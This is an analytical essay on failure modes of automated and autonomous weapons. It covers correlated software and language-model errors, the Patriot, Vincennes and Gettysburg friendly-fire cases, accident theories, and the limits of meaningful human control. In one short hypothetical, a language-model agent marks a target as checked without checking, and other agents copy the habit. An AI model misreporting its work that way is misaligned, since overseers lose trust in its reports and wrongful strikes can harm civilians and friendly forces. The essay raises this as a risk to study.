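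Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust. Twenty-three versions gave the right results more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed together. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened in only about 126 tests if the versions had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

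About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Copying between classmates is unlikely, because the common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which.

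The published counts can also be used to estimate how much a majority vote would have helped. An average version failed about 700 times in a million tests. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two would have failed on the same test about 37 times in a million. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened only about once in a million tests. Separate programming with a majority vote would therefore have been roughly 19 times as reliable as a single version in this experiment, a much smaller improvement than the theory predicted.

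The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would hold for others. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. Sceptics can question independence even if the result does not hold everywhere. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, so anyone who relies on it is making an assumption.

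### Shared errors among AI models

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. But if one model writes all the implementations, they may share its misunderstandings.

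Using models from different companies protects less against shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and makers differed, so better models may make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common. The study tested language models answering questions. Target recognisers from two contractors could make more independent errors, but probably not if both contractors start from the same public model or buy the same image collection.

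Errors might also spread from one AI agent to another. Suppose several language-model agents plan strikes together and can read one another's work. If one of them marks a target as checked without checking it, and nobody objects, the others might start doing the same.

Agents that behaved well when tested alone could then fail together, even if they did not start with the same flaw. A munition with a fixed image recogniser could not pick up a habit in this way, but it could act on a false target that another munition sends it.

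### Diversity and staggered fielding in weapons

Civilian engineers have often run different programs for the same task and stopped the system when their results differed, which is easier than deciding which program is right. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the aircraft could land safely without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results.

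An autonomous weapon could similarly require two different recognisers to agree before it attacks. If each wrongly accepts a harmless object 1 percent of the time and a tenth of those errors have a shared cause, the earlier formula gives a wrongful attack rate of about 0.11 percent. The weapon would also miss more real targets, nearly 10 percent of them if each recogniser independently misses 5 percent. That may be acceptable for a drone that can come back later, but much less so for a ship's defence against incoming missiles.

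Designers can reduce shared errors further by using different kinds of evidence, such as radar and infrared images, since a painted decoy that fools a camera may not fool a radar. But a mistake in the instructions can still make every device fail at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* gives the example of someone who sets a clock radio, a wind-up clock and a mobile phone for an early appointment. A power cut cannot silence all three, but none will help if the owner sets them all for seven in the evening. Likewise, two excellent recognisers will both classify an ambulance as a target if their instructions count every moving vehicle as one.

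Armed forces can also stagger fielding by giving new software to a small part of the fleet first. If 100 of 1,000 drones receive a faulty version, the other 900 cannot fail from that fault. But a trial period is likely to reveal only faults that appear fairly often. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 10,000 flying hours, and each of the 100 drones flies 20 hours in a month-long trial. The chance of seeing the fault in those 2,000 hours is about 18 percent, so more than four times out of five the faulty version would go on to the whole fleet.

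A longer trial would reveal more faults, but it would also keep most of the fleet on older software, which may have known weaknesses. In wartime, commanders may not want to wait. An enemy who discovers a flaw during the trial has a reason not to exploit it until every unit has the new version.

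## Accidents with automated weapons and three explanations of them

Much of the argument about autonomous weapons rests on hypothetical drones and assumed error rates. The closest real evidence comes from air defence systems, whose software classifies what the radar detects and recommends or carries out an attack while a crew supervises. The American Patriot, one of these systems, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. People approved both shots, so the accidents show how software and its operators can fail together, but not what a weapon would do with no human in the loop. Researchers disagree about the causes.

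### The loss of a British Tornado

The Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, says a Patriot missile hit the second aircraft at 23.48 GMT. That was 02.48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts differ on the date.

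Friendly aircraft identify themselves with a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which answers a coded radio signal. The coalition used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. The device later failed, most likely because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen.

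As the Tornado began to descend towards the base, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile. That description was very broad because it covered types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at it. The crew sent a Mode 4 signal and got no answer, and the battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The crew also knew little about what else was in the air. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

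The operators had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, and Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command attributed more of the accident to the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators held that the failed IFF device had led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules.

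The British account fits Perrow's definition of a normal accident fairly well. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, and tighter criteria or a fuller picture of the airspace might have. But these safeguards were not all independent. The inquiry thought the lack of a link to headquarters might also explain why the battery had trouble getting its Mode 1 codes. One late shipment may therefore have removed two safeguards, which would be a common-mode failure.

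### The loss of an American F/A-18

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. The second shootdown came on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying past Karbala in central Iraq on the way back to their aircraft carrier.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the jet, made the same mistake, and decided that the missile was heading for itself and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre ordered two missiles launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan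 White.

Central Command's published summary did not explain how the operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points to "ghost tracks". When Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. If that happened here, the same interference misled both batteries, so they were no more independent than the two dead lines that alarmed Strategic Air Command in 1961.

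The ghost tracks are the best evidence for normal accident theory in the 2003 record, because false tracks could appear even when every radar was working. But the explanation remains uncertain. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in these incidents.

### Two ways to state the error rate

The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. Ding counts three out of 12 by including the F-16 incident, but in that case the aircraft fired on the Patriot. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) over the same period, so Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,500, or 0.005 percent.

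Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. A pilot wants to know how likely a flight is to end this way, while a crew about to fire wants to know how likely the target is to be friendly. Suppose there are *N* friendly flights, each with a chance *q* of drawing fire, and *E* enemy missiles, all of which the battery engages. Then:

**share of engagements that are wrongful = *qN* / (*qN* + *E*)**

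With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, even a tiny *q* makes a large share of engagements wrongful. For only one engagement in 100 to be wrongful, *q* would have to fall to about one in 450,000, 22 times lower than the rate in 2003. Two shootdowns are also too few to measure *q* well, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 5,700 and one in 170,000.

The Defense Science Board estimated that the Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even an error rate that looked excellent in testing could cause deaths. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that the batteries did not fire at six other missiles because of where they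 were likely to land.

The board criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a mass missile attack but not a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It also found that air defence systems shared little data, so a battery could be "very much alone", and that Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Mode 4 had also done badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had made a determined effort to fix it. The board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control.

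### A slow clock at Dhahran and a false descent on the Vincennes

Twelve years earlier, a Patriot had failed in the opposite way, by not firing. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, so each count contained a tiny rounding error. According to the GAO's 1992 report on the failure, after about 100 hours of running the computer's clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

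Specialists already knew about the problem and had written a software patch. But, as Ding recounts, they had not made it a priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Dhahran was not a normal accident, because it had one main cause, which the specialists understood, and a restart would have reset the clock.

The USS Vincennes shootdown is harder to classify. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats, when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner. The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies targets and matches weapons to them. The official investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, yet the crew reported that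 it was descending towards the ship. The crew had about four minutes between first seeing the aircraft and deciding to fire.

The first investigators thought the crew, under stress and expecting an Iranian air attack, had unconsciously fitted the evidence to that expectation. Later researchers put more blame on too much information and an awkward display. In a reconstruction by the naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have learned that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the American one. In another reconstruction, the crew read falling distances as falling altitudes.

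If Dotterway's version is right, the Vincennes accident resembled the false alarms at NORAD, because parts that worked as designed combined to produce a false picture. But the display made either mistake easier because it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitude readings from different times in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of climb or descent and had ended up screaming at a superior about it.

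### Aegis crews, Patriot crews and the USS Gettysburg

On the high reliability view, a weapon's safety depends heavily on the organisation that runs it. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* contrasts the Patriot force of 2003 with the Navy's Aegis crews. Both systems can fire by themselves in some modes. Aegis officers set the rules under which the computer may attack, adjust them to the situation, and train constantly so that they know what it will do. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system and were poorly prepared to question it when it was wrong.

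The contrast is persuasive about the Patriot crews, since the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that their training encouraged this trust. The evidence on Aegis is weaker because, in the decades after the Vincennes, Aegis crews seldom had to tell friends from enemies under sustained attack, though the Navy may well have learned from that accident.

Houthi forces in Yemen began sustained drone and missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea after October 2023. On the night of 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier it was protecting. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

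Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the Navy's investigation. The data network that linked the ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF system was faulty, though the people on watch believed it was working. They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and marked the two jets as "unknown". According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. After the first report of shooting, the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

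All three explanations fit this accident. Several modest failures combined, as Perrow would expect. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, all of which high reliability theorists warn about. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. A Navy officer also told reporters, including one from The War Zone, that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and required a software repair, which supports an explanation based on how the Navy develops its software.

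High reliability theorists can reply that the Gettysburg no longer met their conditions. Williams reports an explanation by Shrivastava and colleagues, in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save effort. This "practical drift" does little harm while each part of an organisation can work on its own, but it leaves the parts unprepared when a crisis forces them to act together. That is plausible for a cruiser that had rejoined its group days before a battle. But the reply also makes high reliability theory very hard to refute, because after any serious accident someone can say that the organisation must already have stopped being reliable.

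Even if the Aegis model works, it is difficult to extend to weapons with no human in the loop, because its safety depends on the crews, who can no longer adjust anything once such a weapon is in flight.

### Ding's explanation: software developed without its users

Ding argues that both older theories begin too late because they concentrate on what happens once a weapon is in service. By then, designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. One study of military aviation mishaps attributed 70 to 90 percent of those decisions to the concept stage.

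The American armed forces have usually bought software through what engineers call the waterfall model. Officials fix the requirements first, a contractor designs and writes the program, and testing and delivery come last. The people who will use the software try it only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding thinks this causes accidents in three ways:

- **Poor displays and controls:** the program meets its specification but is hard to use under pressure. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, said of one early Patriot interface that an insect could land on it and change the settings.
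- **Hidden weaknesses:** the developers don't learn how people will really use the system, as with the long hours of operation at Dhahran.
- **Known faults that remain:** users report a problem, but the design is by then too costly to change.

To give the older theories a fair chance, Ding chose three accidents that other writers had already used to illustrate them. Scharre, for instance, had cited the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. If Ding is right, investigators should find predictable problems that go back to the contract and requirements. If normal accident theory is right, they should find new and surprising interactions, and if high reliability theory is right, they should find crews who lacked the training or experience to keep a small mistake from growing.

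The third accident involved a ship's steering system rather than a weapon. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched the system to a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled each propeller's thrust. The system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and its designers had not consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use machines. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

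The McCain's captain often used the backup mode, partly because some of the automated functions were hard to understand. High reliability theorists usually value this freedom to depart from standard practice, but here it removed built-in safeguards. On the other hand, the crew were acutely tired and poorly trained on the system, conditions those theorists would expect to find behind an accident.

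Ding's fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days, using planning software from its development unit, Kessel Run. The unit built its programs in short cycles and tested each version with users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the developers worked with its users and installed several fixes within 12 hours.

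| Case | Normal accidents | High reliability | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Aegis reassigns a track number and misleads the crew | A crew with little experience of Aegis in combat misreads the data | The display lacks a climb indicator that an engineer had requested |
| Patriot, 2003 | Nearby radars create a false track, and there is little time to decide | Inexperienced crews rely too much on the machine | Known weaknesses in identification go unrepaired |
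| McCain, 2017 | Separate controls for each propeller add complexity in crowded waters | A tired, poorly trained crew uses an unsafe mode | Designers choose touch screens without consulting sailors |
| Kabul, 2021 | An overloaded system under time pressure should be prone to failure | A 17-day rush leaves no time for gradual learning | Developers in touch with users repair the software quickly |

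The strongest evidence for Ding's theory is that some of the warnings came before the accidents. The GAO reported on Aegis three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, but it had finished its interviews in March, before the accident. It found that tests of the system had been unrealistic and that crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks. Ding also shows that official inquiries tend to miss such causes because military officers usually run them and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

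The comparison between the failures and the success is much weaker. If most American military software came from the waterfall model, so did most of the systems that never had a serious accident, and Ding's four cases do not show how the accident rates compare. The success, in Kabul, was a single mission in which the software scheduled flights. A software failure could have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, but the software did not have to decide within a minute whether to fire. Ding acknowledges both limits and doubts that continuous updating is suitable for nuclear command.

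Better software development would not have removed every cause of the Patriot shootdowns either. It could have narrowed the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, but it would not have delivered the battery's missing communications equipment or routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. Frequent updates are also harder for weapons that use machine learning, because each retrained version needs fresh testing. Developers may therefore have to involve users early and often while the weapon is a prototype, and change it much less freely once it is in service.

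Ding wants to keep the older theories, because poor development can explain why an armed force has a complex, tightly coupled weapon, or why a good crew cannot make it safe.

### Whether normal accident theory can be tested

Hopkins objects that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough for anyone to measure them. Perrow admitted in *Normal Accidents* that he had placed technologies on his chart by his own judgement and knew of no reliable way to measure either property.

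How tightly coupled the Patriot battery was depended on what was approaching it, which the crew did not know. They had one minute to decide, which suggests tight coupling, but if they had waited, the Tornado would probably have stopped looking like a missile. In that sense there was slack, though their training discouraged them from using it. Against a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

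Critics also say that the theory can explain any accident after the fact. Almost every serious accident involves several failures, and an investigator who looks long enough will find some that interacted in a way nobody expected. Perrow could reply that the theory excludes some accidents, since he refused to call Challenger and Fukushima normal accidents, but he made those judgments after they had happened. A better test would be to rank weapons by complexity and coupling in advance and compare their accidents over similar amounts of use.

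Such a test would need far more data than one war provides. Suppose the Patriot would shoot down an average of two friendly aircraft in a war like that of 2003, and a simpler design would shoot down an average of one. By chance alone, the simpler design would still shoot down two or more in about 26 percent of such wars, and the Patriot would shoot down one or none in about 41 percent, so the simpler design could easily end a war with the worse record.

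The most damaging of the three objections is that known faults with known remedies are not "normal". Hopkins has raised it against Perrow's original case, Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse had already shown the most dangerous part of the combination of failures that Perrow argues was new.

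A defender of Perrow can say that large systems have long lists of known faults, and that people recognise the important ones only after an accident. This is a reasonable defence of the engineers who postponed the Dhahran patch, but it does not excuse the neglect of Mode 4, which had failed repeatedly and visibly in exercises. Ding, citing Scharre, adds that testers had already found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught crews about it. This type of accident was therefore foreseeable, though the exact sequence that destroyed the Tornado may have been a surprise.

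The F/A-18 case is the best candidate for a normal accident under Perrow's definition, followed by the Vincennes, but both classifications rest on unconfirmed reconstructions of what happened. They also depend on whether "unforeseen" means that the designers did not expect an interaction or that careful designers could not have expected it. Ding argues that if Aegis did reassign the airliner's track number, its developers should have anticipated the confusion and at least made the system alert the operator.

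Leveson and her colleagues avoid this dispute by treating safety as a matter of control. Engineers first identify the states that a system must never enter, then build in constraints to prevent them, often without predicting every path to them. They could know that a Patriot might fire at a returning aircraft without foreseeing a power failure in the Tornado or a late shipment of radios. The safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended would protect such an aircraft whatever had gone wrong with its IFF, provided that the aircraft could find the corridor and the battery's crew knew where the corridor was. They would also give an enemy missile in the same corridor a better chance of hitting the radar.

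## What meaningful human control can and cannot prevent

A person approved each of the Patriot's mistaken shots in 2003, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved either aircraft. Campaigners and many governments want a stricter standard, called meaningful human control. Broadly, people must understand a weapon's use of force, limit it and be able to stop it. Pressing a button because a computer recommends it does not meet the standard. Governments disagree about the details. Normal accident theory suggests that people will lack this kind of control in many of the emergencies where they need it.

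### How the standard developed

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on its government's policy. Ministers had promised that people would always control British weapons, and the group asked what that control would consist of. It wanted meaningful human control over every individual attack. A commander who switched on a weapon and let it search for targets for a week would presumably not meet that standard, despite having decided to use it.

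Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats. They began with two situations they expected most people to reject, one in which a machine applies force with no human control at all and one in which a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without being clearly aware of what is happening. To exclude both, they asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for accurate information about the goal, the weapon and its surroundings. They also wanted people to be able to act and intervene in time, and to be accountable for the results. Control in their sense begins with design and testing before a war and continues through investigations after it.

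In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. UNIDIR's hypothetical weapon that attacks any unidentified moving vehicle fails this condition when an ambulance drives in, because the software does not respond to the commander's reason not to fire.

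The "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. An officer who signs for a weapon without understanding it does not satisfy this condition.

Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. A simple munition used against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea might meet both with no human in the loop. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did approve the launch, but the system did not respond to the best reason not to fire, that the aircraft was friendly. The two conditions therefore explain better than the labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop" why approval is not enough.

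The tracking and tracing conditions are less useful to a commander who has to decide whether to launch. In a normal accident, the weapon does something that nobody foresaw or had a reason to want. That attack fails the tracking condition, and it is doubtful whether anyone understood the system well enough to meet the tracing condition. A commander can judge that a weapon will probably meet both conditions, but cannot guarantee it without ruling out normal accidents.

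### The American wording and its current status

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, requires US weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the American counterpart to "meaningful human control". The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The causes it lists include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. The aim of minimising consequences implies that the Pentagon expected some failures despite its precautions.

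Judgment is easier to provide than control. A commander can exercise judgment by studying an area, choosing a weapon and launching it, yet have no control over the weapon afterwards. The word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment is enough. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, but the Arms Control Association found that the new version still did not explain the phrase. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

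The directive's more specific rules matter more for accidents. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within geographical limits and can be shut off. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. But in 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. The deputy secretary can also waive most of it for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of such waivers within 30 days, with its reasons and the waiver's expected length, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

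The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to update the directive (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego says that the memorandum allowed 90 days and that one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed in early September, but it appears that the Pentagon had not published a new version by the start of December. Gallego worries that a faster process could shorten testing or give operators less chance to exercise judgment.

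Congress may write some of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that emphasises human judgment and ultimate responsibility. The bill also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, but does not spell out what human judgment would look like. The reporting rule might do more for safety than the general language about human judgment, because it would produce some of the accident data that researchers now lack.

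The armed forces are preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn and that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

### The objection from normal accident theory

To prevent a wrongful attack, a person needs information about what is happening, an understanding of what it means, time to act and the authority to do so. Interactive complexity takes away the information and understanding, and tight coupling takes away the time. Authority depends more on the organisation, but a crew whose training discourages questioning the machine may not use its formal authority.

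| What a person needs | How it can be missing | What can partly restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows only the software's own conclusions | A separate sensor or a direct report from someone nearby |
| Understanding | Failures combine in a way nobody has seen | A simpler weapon with a narrower task |
| Time | The weapon attacks faster than people can check | A pause, or a limit on attacks before renewed approval |
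| Authority | Superiors penalise hesitation, or only a distant commander can stop the attack | A rule that anyone on the crew may order a halt |

The four requirements also depend on one another. A crew that lacks information needs more time to understand the situation, and a commander who has authority but no information may stop the wrong system. A single failure can remove several of them at once. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, its supervisor loses both its camera feed and the means to call it back.

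In a 2019 article comparing military AI with nuclear weapons, Maas concluded that many military uses of AI will remain susceptible to normal accidents, so assurances of meaningful human control are "largely inadequate". This means that a government can sincerely promise to keep people in control and still be unable to keep the promise, but it doesn't show that human control is useless. Maas's claim covers "many" applications rather than all of them, so slow or simple weapons may be exceptions.

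Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, was equally doubtful in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He expected complex, opaque and interactive technologies to lead to accidents, unplanned effects and sabotage, and concluded that keeping humans in the loop appeared "to be of little and declining benefit". He recommended designing systems so that people can limit the damage and recover from a failure, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and working with opponents on shared reporting and contingency plans. He did not ask the United States to give up these technologies.

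The record of the nuclear forces supports a narrower claim, that the benefit of a human in the loop depends mainly on whether that person has independent evidence and enough time to use it. In June 1980, the people in the loop at Strategic Air Command recognised a false warning because they had a few minutes and separate sensor data. The Patriot crews had much less time and relied on screens that displayed the computer's mistaken classification. Danzig's "declining" is plausible where weapons are becoming faster, but "little" is too sweeping for a drone that can circle while its controller looks again.

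### Experiments on people who supervise machines

People who have good information and enough time may still not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's wrong recommendations.

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task while watching a set of gauges that were always correct. Some worked without help, and others had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded only about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for those working without it. When the aid gave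 wrong advice, the students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that airline pilots in a simulator behaved similarly to students in a laboratory, who have little experience and nothing to lose. The pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message that no other instrument confirmed, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. The crew of the Vincennes, who reported that a climbing airliner was descending, may have made the same kind of mistake.

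Adding a second person does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the machine did not flag and to follow its wrong advice. This is the human counterpart of a common-mode failure, because both crew members rely on the same machine. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems.

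Supervisors of a reliable machine also stop watching it closely. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. They did well in either case if monitoring was their only task. An armed force could therefore improve supervision by giving the supervisor nothing else to do, but it would lose one advantage of automation, which is that fewer people can run more weapons.

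In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control of an automated car at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. An emergency would make many of them react faster, though not necessarily better. A defensive system that makes ten attacks a minute would make four before the slowest driver resumed control. A weapon's supervisor would also have to decide whether anything was wrong, which these drivers did not have to do.

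None of these experiments involved real weapons. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to the military problem in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), where they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. A short course on a new weapon might therefore leave its operators trusting it too much. However, the participants were members of the public, and soldiers with long training on one system may behave differently.

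The number of weapons per supervisor also matters. Suppose each drone proposes six targets an hour and a careful check takes two minutes. One person can then check the proposals from five drones. If commanders assign that person 20 drones, each proposal gets 30 seconds, with no breaks. A human still checks every proposal, but the checks are much less useful. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many participants in UN discussions warned that faster decisions in combat leave less time for informed human judgment.

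### Stopping the second error

Defenders of human control can accept all of this and still reply that even a poor supervisor may stop a series of mistakes. Suppose a drone carries six missiles, and a fault makes it propose one false target after another. Its controller recognises a false target only 35 percent of the time, which is about how often the students in the 1999 experiment resisted wrong advice. After recognising one, the controller grounds the drone. The chance that at least *k* missiles are fired is then 0.65ᵏ, and the average number is:

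**0.65 + 0.65² + … + 0.65⁶ ≈ 1.7**

Without a controller, the drone would make six wrongful attacks. This controller would prevent the first attack only about a third of the time, but would prevent more than 70 percent of the total. The controller may do better than calculated, since the result of the first strike can reveal that something is wrong.

But the calculation assumes that each proposal gives the controller an independent chance to notice the fault. If all the false targets look equally convincing, a controller who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. In the extreme case, the controller recognises either all six or none, and the average rises to 0.65 × 6, or 3.9. A controller who sees only the drone's pictures is closer to this case than one who also hears from troops near the target.

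This reply is strongest for weapons that attack repeatedly with some time between attacks. If a munition strikes only once, people can only stop launching more. The reply is also weak where the first error matters most, such as an attack that starts a war.

### Control before the attack

People can also control a weapon before they launch it, by choosing what it may attack and limiting the time, area and number of attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions allow for such control, and so does the American directive with its geographical limits.

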